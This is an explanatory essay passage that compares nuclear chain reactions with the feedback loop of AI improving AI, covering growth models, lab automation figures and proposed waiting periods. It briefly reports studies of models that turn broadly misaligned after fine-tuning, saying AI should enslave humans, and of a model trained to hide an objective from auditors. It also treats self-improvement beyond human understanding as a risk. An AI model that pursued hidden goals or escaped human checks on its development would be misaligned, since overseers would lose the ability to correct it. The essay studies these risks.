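People disagree about who deserves credit for the extra channels. Bankoff names Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design team, who added a third to the capacity because chemical engineers normally did. Rhodes names Greenewalt, who feared that the uranium might need a second layer of aluminum against corrosion, and says Wheeler had assured Greenewalt that no unknown poison existed. Babcock says he and Wheeler pressed for the channels as a general reserve because successive small design changes were using up reactivity.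 *The Manhattan Project* adds that some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious. In none of these accounts did anyone choose the number of channels with xenon in mind. The reserve worked because it could make up for a loss of reactivity from any cause, but it would not have helped if something unexpected had added reactivity.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, two and a half times as much. Wellerstein explains in *Castle Bravo at 60* (2014) that the fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and lithium-7 to stay inert, but the bomb's fast neutrons turned lithium-7 into tritium as well. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, only 40% of the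 lithium was lithium-6, so the designers had discounted most of the lithium.

The wind then carried fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The success of Mike, the first full hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, had made this worse. Planners had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship before that test, but its yield was about as expected and monitors measured puzzlingly little fallout. *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history of the 1954 test, records that planners then thought they could run that year's series without evacuating nearby atolls. Wellerstein points out that the wind had blown most of Mike's fallout north, and the monitors had mapped only the small part that went south. Mike also couldn't have revealed the error about lithium, because it didn't use any.

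At both Hanford and Bikini, then, people relied on a tested theory in conditions that the tests had not covered. At Hanford they had a reserve, but at Bikini they had just given up a precaution because the previous test went well. Engineers can use theory to work out how large a margin to leave for the dangers they know about. For other dangers, they have to choose a margin without knowing how large it should be, and they may be tempted to make it smaller if their past predictions were good.

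In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) uses Castle Bravo to illustrate his worry that a superintelligence would speed up science and so uncover unsuspected dangers faster than institutions could respond. If Nielsen is right, even developers who understood their AI system as well as Fermi understood his pile would not be safe from what it might discover.

### What AI developers can forecast

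AI developers do have a forecasting method that resembles the nightly foil counts. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its training loss measures how badly it does so. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power. The curve has roughly the form

L = a/Cᵇ + c

where C is the computing power, c is the error that no amount of computing removes, and a and b come from fitting the curve to small training runs. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. OpenAI (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, described using one to forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with far less computing power, in some cases 10,000 times less. That is a much longer extrapolation than Fermi's last two layers.

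But Fermi also had a theory of what the pile would do once his ratio reached zero. No comparable theory predicts a model's abilities from its loss. OpenAI did forecast how many programming problems of moderate difficulty GPT-4 would solve. But on another test, in which models judged whether a bet had been wise regardless of its outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

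A model's abilities are hard to forecast partly because completing a task can require getting every step right. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many abilities appear suddenly because all-or-nothing scoring hides smooth improvement. In such cases a finer measure would make the ability easier to forecast, if developers knew beforehand which ability to measure.

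Results since then have been mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published data and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. Broad averages are more predictable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A developer can use such a trend to guess when agents will manage day-long projects, but not which new skills will come with them.

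Forecasts of a model's motives are even weaker. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class. The researchers had not expected any of this. As with lithium-7, the people who added an ingredient did not know about one of its effects.

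Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison therefore holds up well on motives. They go further in an imagined dialogue about people stacking bricks that nobody understands. One character sees no reason to stop while scientists disagree about where the danger begins, and the other replies that the disagreement is itself a reason to stop. The Chicago team's experience complicates that argument, because the team began building without knowing exactly where the critical point was. It could safely find that point as it built, since the nightly counts would show when it was getting close and a single strip of cadmium would stop the reaction. An AI developer who wanted to proceed the same way would need a measurement that gives similar warning of dangerous motives, which the training loss does not provide.

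Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, may eventually provide one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the steps by which one of Anthropic's models produced its answers. They found, for example, that it chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. But their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

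Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested such tools more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. The experimenters could score the teams because they had planted the goal, but with an ordinary model nobody has an answer to check against.

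## Whether AI improving AI has a critical threshold

Fermi's team could count neutrons and calculate where its pile would go critical because fissions are all much alike. Discoveries have no such common unit, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* when he asked what an AI's average multiplication factor would be. He also doubted that economists had measured how many discoveries it takes to produce the next one. Readers pointed him to endogenous growth theory, the study of how an economy generates its own technical progress, and researchers have since used it to look for a threshold in AI.

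### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) sorted the possible answers by the value of k, though he said he intended no argument by analogy. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. This could happen if each equal step in ability took exponentially more work, so that w units of work produced a gain of log(w). A thousand units of work would then produce a gain of 6.908. Reinvesting that gain would raise the next one to 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing.

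If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion." Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, the world economy is already full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Any single AI would contribute only a tiny part of progress in computer science. AI would therefore speed up the whole economy gradually, perhaps until it doubled every month to a year, and no one project would get far ahead of the rest. According to one commenter's account of the 2008 debate, Hanson gave Yudkowsky's scenario a probability below 10%.

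Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion was the more likely outcome. He argued that people have used the gains from farming, science and computers to improve almost everything except their own brains, whose neurons are no faster than before. An AI could rewrite its own software or obtain more hardware, so he expected it to grow much faster than anything in human history. He called such an AI "prompt critical" because it could use its gains to improve itself further without waiting for new chip factories.

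The two men therefore disagreed about whether past growth, which came from unimproved human brains, helps predict how fast researchers that can improve themselves would progress. Neither had measured the returns on self-improvement.

### A growth model with a threshold

Recent models measure how much computing power an AI system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, rather than counting discoveries. They treat halving that amount as doubling software efficiency.

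Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If this faster sequence continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so each doubling takes more papers than the last, but progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

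The general model needs two numbers. Write A for software efficiency and E for research effort:

rate of improvement ∝ E^λ × A^(1 − h)

The number λ accounts for duplicated work among researchers working at the same time. If λ is 0.7, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The number h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If h is 0.5 and effort stays constant, each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

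Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A, because twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with A gives

rate of improvement ∝ A^p, where p = 1 + λ − h

The growth exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than h. The same is true of the returns ratio, λ/h, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. With λ = 0.7 and h = 0.5, p is 1.2 and the returns ratio is 1.4. Swapping the two values gives a p of 0.8 and a ratio of about 0.7.

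Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before it, which is about 15% longer at p = 0.8 and about 13% shorter at p = 1.2. These changes compound with each doubling. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| p | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | about 10 years |
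| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | just under 3 years |

At p = 1.2 the model reaches infinity after about 46 months. Nobody expects that to happen in reality, so the model must stop fitting before then.

A returns ratio below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Forethought works through an example with a ratio of 0.7. It leaves out duplication and assumes that full automation has already cut the first doubling to a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

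### Why p = 1 is a different threshold from k = 1

When k is fixed above 1, a reactor's power grows exponentially, so its doubling time stays constant. In the AI model, growth is exponential at the threshold, p = 1, and above it each doubling takes less time than the last. A reactor would behave that way only if its rising power kept increasing k.

The comparison also fails below the threshold. In a subcritical pile, the reaction dies away or settles at a level that the neutron source can maintain. In the model, an AI process with p = 0.8 keeps improving without limit, eventually in proportion to the fifth power of time. So p determines whether the percentage growth rate rises, not whether there is any growth at all, as k does for a reaction.

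In a nuclear pile, the amount of uranium and graphite sets the multiplication factor, k, and the number of neutrons can then grow without more material being added. The simple AI model has one variable instead of two, because capability drives its own growth. Fire may be a closer comparison, since burning releases heat and heat makes things burn faster.

If AI does only part of the research, the share it does is a second variable. This share is a little like the number of bricks in a reactor, because people can increase it step by step, and each increase strengthens the loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The analogy is imperfect because better AI systems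 can also take over more of the work, whereas neutrons can't add bricks to a reactor.

AI companies are still hiring people and buying chips, so it is hard to tell how strong the feedback loop is on its own. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore define "self-sustaining acceleration" as acceleration that would continue with no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. According to Chan and colleagues, the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough for this, but gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

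Yudkowsky's problem about units also remains. At p = 0.8, each month adds more efficiency than the month before but a smaller percentage, so his "average multiplication factor" would be above 1 if measured in units of efficiency and below 1 if measured in doublings. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar example from chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Ord does find one result that holds on both kinds of scale, which is that if a measure would reach infinity in a finite time, so would its logarithm.

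### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers can estimate the returns ratio before AI does all the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency in some field by the growth rate of human research effort. In Forethought's rough example, which covers algorithms of all kinds, the median efficiency gain was 28% a year and the number of people trained or employed in American computing grew by about 7% a year, so the ratio is about 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating that figure with great caution.

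Most of the more careful estimates come from the research group Epoch AI or build on its data. Forethought uses Epoch AI's results for image recognition and several neighboring fields, including computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1) and programs that solve logic puzzles (3.5). Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced newer estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields. Davidson and Houlden (2025) chose a central value of 1.2 for their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

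Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focused on the computing power needed to run a model, because the size of an automated workforce depends on it. The other estimates mostly concern the computing power needed to train a model. He gave most weight to the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and pooled this with three estimates from training. On the pooled measure, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. The science questions alone would give about 1.36.

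| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, used by Forethought | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Epoch AI, used by Forethought | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

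Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The rows are also not fully independent, since three of them concern computer vision. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field, which could make the ratio too high or too low.

Eth and Davidson's best guess was higher, at about 1 to 4. They thought improvements made after a model's main training might as much as double the ratio, and that new capabilities might plausibly double it again. They then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would no longer be growing. These adjustments rest on judgment and are larger than most of the gaps between the estimates in the table.

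Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's numbers would imply after full automation. The averages are λ = 1.40 and h = 1.01, so p is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated work would make the rate less than double. With λ = 1 and the same p, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

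Efficiency may also be too narrow a measure. In the standard model, enough mediocre researchers can always replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model has a second requirement, that AI take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold up everything else. To estimate the speed, he used newer figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which show the length of tasks that AI can complete with 50% reliability doubling about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. This gives a second returns ratio of 3.45, again with a wide range, from 0.60 to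 8.22.

Acceleration requires both ratios to exceed 1. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

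Other feedback loops could also help software sustain the acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several kinds of research that help one another, and an economy that spends part of its growing output on more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, the model reached infinity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, but the two chip loops take much longer to complete a cycle than the software loop.

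### Whether computing power limits the loop

All these estimates come from years when researchers had growing amounts of computing power, which they need to test their ideas. Some ideas also help much more at large scale. The transformer, for example, the design behind today's language models, brings relatively small gains unless developers train with a lot of computing power. If hardware growth made some of the past software gains possible, the historical returns ratio overstates the returns for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

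The size of the correction depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose that computing power has a weight of two thirds in research input and labor has a weight of one third. Doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips then raises total research input by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Ho and Whitfill found that these weights would cut effective returns to about a third of their original value, bringing them below 1. Even the 1.9 for language models would fall to about 0.6.

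Other formulas put a ceiling on how much AI can speed up software progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a common economic formula in which an unlimited supply of extremely capable AI researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast. The formula has a parameter, ρ, that equals 1 when labor and computing power can fully replace each other and is negative when a shortage of either one limits the result. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights on labor and computing power, the maximum speedup is 2⁵, or 32. That ceiling would prevent endless acceleration, but a year of progress at today's pace would take only about 12 days.

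Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments each time efficiency doubles, the number of experiments keeps pace with the number of researchers. AI researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, or work on methods that need little computing power. They might also learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it forecast some of GPT-4's properties.

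The reply fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. More efficient software lets developers run an old experiment with less computing power, but it also lets them train a more powerful model on the same chips, and they may learn little about that model from the old experiment. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI labs for 2014 to 2024 to test whether research labor can substitute for computing power. They found that it can in one version of their analysis, but not in the version that assumes experiments must grow along with the largest models, which makes a software explosion impossible.

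Nobody outside the companies can yet tell which version is right. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so his results can't show that an explosion would happen even if that computing power were limited.

### How far away the limits are

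Skeptics and their opponents agree that no process accelerates forever. Forethought accepts that the returns ratio must fall to zero at the physical limit of what a fixed stock of hardware can do, because more research would then bring no further progress. But Eth and Davidson see no good reason why that limit should be just above the first AI system that can do all AI research. Humans were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and are probably not the most intelligent possible. The first such AI system will also probably need far more computation for its training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could be made much more efficient.

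Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 20 to 53 doublings, before limits take effect. With p = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the first twenty doublings would take about three and a half years, and the last of them about two weeks. A runaway pile has limits too, but they do little to protect people nearby.

We therefore learn little from the existence of a limit without an estimate of how high it is. The skeptics' better argument is that acceleration ends as soon as the returns ratio falls below 1, which must happen before software reaches its physical limit and could happen long before. Ord lists several limits below the physical one, including those set by neural networks, silicon chips and gaps in the training data. Much recent progress has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited computing power might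 not produce good judgment in fields where nobody can score the answers reliably.

### Why local measurements cannot settle it

Ord points out that the standard model assumes p never changes. Without that assumption, even a precise measurement of p above 1 would not show that A will reach infinity in a finite time. For example, if the rate of improvement were proportional to A × log(A), every measurement of p would be slightly above 1 and growth would be faster than exponential, but A would still be finite at any given time. A process could also have a measured p below 1 for years and accelerate later.

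Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion in this strict sense. He still counts a p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against it, and would also track how p changes over time. Rising growth rates alone don't prove that an explosion will occur. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than any exponential but would not reach infinity in a finite time.

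Fermi's measurements were local too, but he had a theory he could use to work out what they implied for a larger pile. AI researchers have no such theory of how the returns ratio changes as AI improves, and their measurements are much rougher. If Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is only 10% too high, the true ratio is below 1, and software progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down instead of speeding up.

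## How long each round of AI improvement takes

In practice, AI improves in rounds, although growth models like these treat improvement as continuous, with each gain taking effect immediately. Researchers must develop a method, train a model with it and test that model before it can help with the next method. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Ord thinks people who model an intelligence explosion have neglected it.

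### Why the rounds have to shrink

If every round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into a decade, and ten finite improvements add up to a finite total, however large each one is. Growth therefore can't become infinite by any particular date. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length, such as a week.

For growth to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many rounds have to fit into that time, so the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length stays finite. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, all the rounds together take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years. If the first round again takes a year, but the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, the rounds still shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. The first ten take 2.9 years,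 the first thousand 7.5 years and the first million 14.4 years.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 in which each round takes half as long as the last. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. If AIs did the work behind those doublings and ran on the faster chips themselves, each doubling would halve the time they needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, computing speed would become infinite after four. Ord finds the example instructive but impractical, because each new generation of chips has needed more research and capital than the last, and manufacturers can only bring out new chips so quickly.

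The size of each improvement has little effect on whether growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord proves that this happens exactly when all the rounds together take a finite time and their gains add up without limit. In one of his examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it has 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, yet A becomes infinite after about a century.

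So the danger of growth depends little on whether it would ever become infinite. Ord similarly writes that AI research running at a steady ten times the human pace would deliver a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

He also warns against confusing generation time with doubling time, which economists' models usually track. Suppose each round takes a year, and the first doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by 16. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to three, although people still have a year between one system and the next. They can use that year to test the system and learn from its mistakes, but they then have to cope with a much bigger jump.

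### Loops that take seconds and loops that take decades

AI can improve AI in several ways that take very different amounts of time. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. AI could also fine-tune its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or design better chips for existing factories.

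Ord doubts that the quickest loops can improve AI much on their own, because each covers only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its scaffold around an unchanged model might make some gains, but would probably soon run out of them. He also expects every loop to have some minimum duration, even if AI can shorten it a lot.

Ord therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have four phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at a pace that human researchers set. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

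Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference between the phases. Suppose each round improves AI by 30%, the first takes six months, and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. In a year of six-month rounds, AI improves by 69%. After 17 rounds, or a little over four years, each round takes about a month, and AI then improves about 23-fold a year. Without the minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into the first five years, but even with it, few institutions could keep up with the rate of progress.

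### A parallel with delayed neutrons

Delayed neutrons set a reactor's pace because the prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction alone. Yudkowsky uses part of this idea when he describes a "prompt critical" AI, which wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories. The range of feedback loops that Ord describes suggests a broader parallel, in which training runs or human judgment set the pace of AI improvement as delayed neutrons do in a reactor.

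Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement leads on average to 0.8 further improvements through quick routes, such as better scaffolds, and to another 0.3 that need a new training run. The total is 1.1, so the process grows. But a chain of quick improvements eventually stops by itself, after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 improvements. Those five lead to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 new chains after the next training run. The number of improvements therefore grows by 50% per training run, whether the quick steps take a second or an hour.

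If the quick routes improve from 0.8 to 0.95, each chain contains 20 improvements and leads to six new ones after the next run. At 1, the quick routes sustain themselves and growth no longer depends on training runs. A forecaster who had spent years watching growth from one training run to the next would then badly underestimate its speed.

This reading is untested, and the parallel has an important weakness. Prompt and delayed neutrons are alternative routes from one fission to the next, whereas many steps in AI research form a sequence that every improvement has to go through. If a team spends two months on ideas and code and three months on training, doing the first part instantly would only cut the round from five months to three. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that faster programming can raise output only up to a limit if the other work is a strict bottleneck. A reader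 of his post calculated that the limit would be twice the original output if the other work used to take half the time. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

In a strict sequence, the slow step limits the pace however much the quick steps improve. The limit disappears only if somebody removes the slow step or makes it much faster. Reactor operators don't have to worry about losing this limit, because the share of delayed neutrons depends on the fuel and changes slowly and predictably. AI companies, however, are working hard to remove their slow steps.

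Human judgment about what to try next is one of those steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared the choices of Anthropic's model Claude with human researchers' choices at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article describes the score both as matching the human's judgment and as picking a better step, which are different things. Either way, human judgment may not be the slow step for much longer.

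### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

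The 26% that Chan and colleagues cite for August comes from the measure of how much research AI performs. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated each task on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works fully autonomously.

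Level 4 accounted for 26% of the work. At this level AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached level 5.

The obvious weakness is that Claude was rating Claude. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up work that people lead, so the true speedup could be higher. Anthropic estimated that its research had become significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

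Outside evaluators have had trouble settling the matter even with good access. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

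OpenAI counted successes instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which it published in November, estimates how often its coding agents finished research tasks without human help. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, the success rates roughly doubled or better between March and October:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
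| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The hours are estimates of human effort, not measured times. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, because Anthropic estimated AI's role across its research as a whole, while OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded at the tasks they attempted. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents get better, which would hide some of the improvement.

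A round of AI research contains many such tasks. If an agent has a 46% chance of finishing each one and the chances are independent, it finishes five in a row without help about 2% of the time. At March's success rate of 23%, it would do so only 0.06% of the time, so doubling the success rate on single tasks made an unaided run of five about 32 times as likely. For now, people have to step in often, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI says they are "still central to AI development." But the need for human help could disappear quickly once success rates are high.

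### Slowing the loop on purpose

AI companies can choose to add delays, whereas reactor designers can't choose how late the delayed neutrons arrive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. That November, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling for legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, by which he means AI that builds its successors without human intervention or understanding.

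Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

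The postponement may matter substantially for Anthropic's position in that race, but it probably does little to delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the later training run can use any new discoveries.

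Amodei also proposed a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model, a company would not be allowed to use it to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. A waiting period does more than a single postponement because it lengthens every round. The AI Futures Project estimated the effects on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

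| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would rather pause AI research altogether while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

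An equation of Ord's helps to explain when a waiting period matters most. In it, the rate of improvement depends on how capable AI was some time T earlier, and a waiting period adds directly to T. Take the simplest case, in which AI does all the research, the rate is proportional to that earlier capability, and there is no other delay. If efficiency would double every D₀ without a wait, it doubles every D with one, where

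D = D₀ × 2^(T/D)

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.8 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 5.3 weeks |

A 14-day wait barely affects slow progress but halves the speed of very fast progress. Delayed neutrons have the opposite effect, holding back slow growth far more than fast growth.

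A waiting period would also be less effective if companies could advance AI research without triggering it. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities," so a company might still make many small improvements, or improve the scaffold around an older model, without waiting. In its estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait, the AI Futures Project generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If small improvements were exempt and could sustain one another, they would be analogous to prompt neutrons.

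To choose a useful waiting period, a regulator would need to know how long the rounds already take. Anthropic's three measures don't include this. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If those times were falling, the regulator could lengthen the waiting period while people still had time to check each model before it helped build the next.

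## Reactors that slow themselves down, and why Chernobyl's sped up

Like a waiting period in a feedback loop, delayed neutrons slow the growth of a chain reaction but don't stop it. In most reactors, growth stops because rising power heats the fuel and water, which lowers k. In the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, rising power could raise k instead.

### How heat changes k

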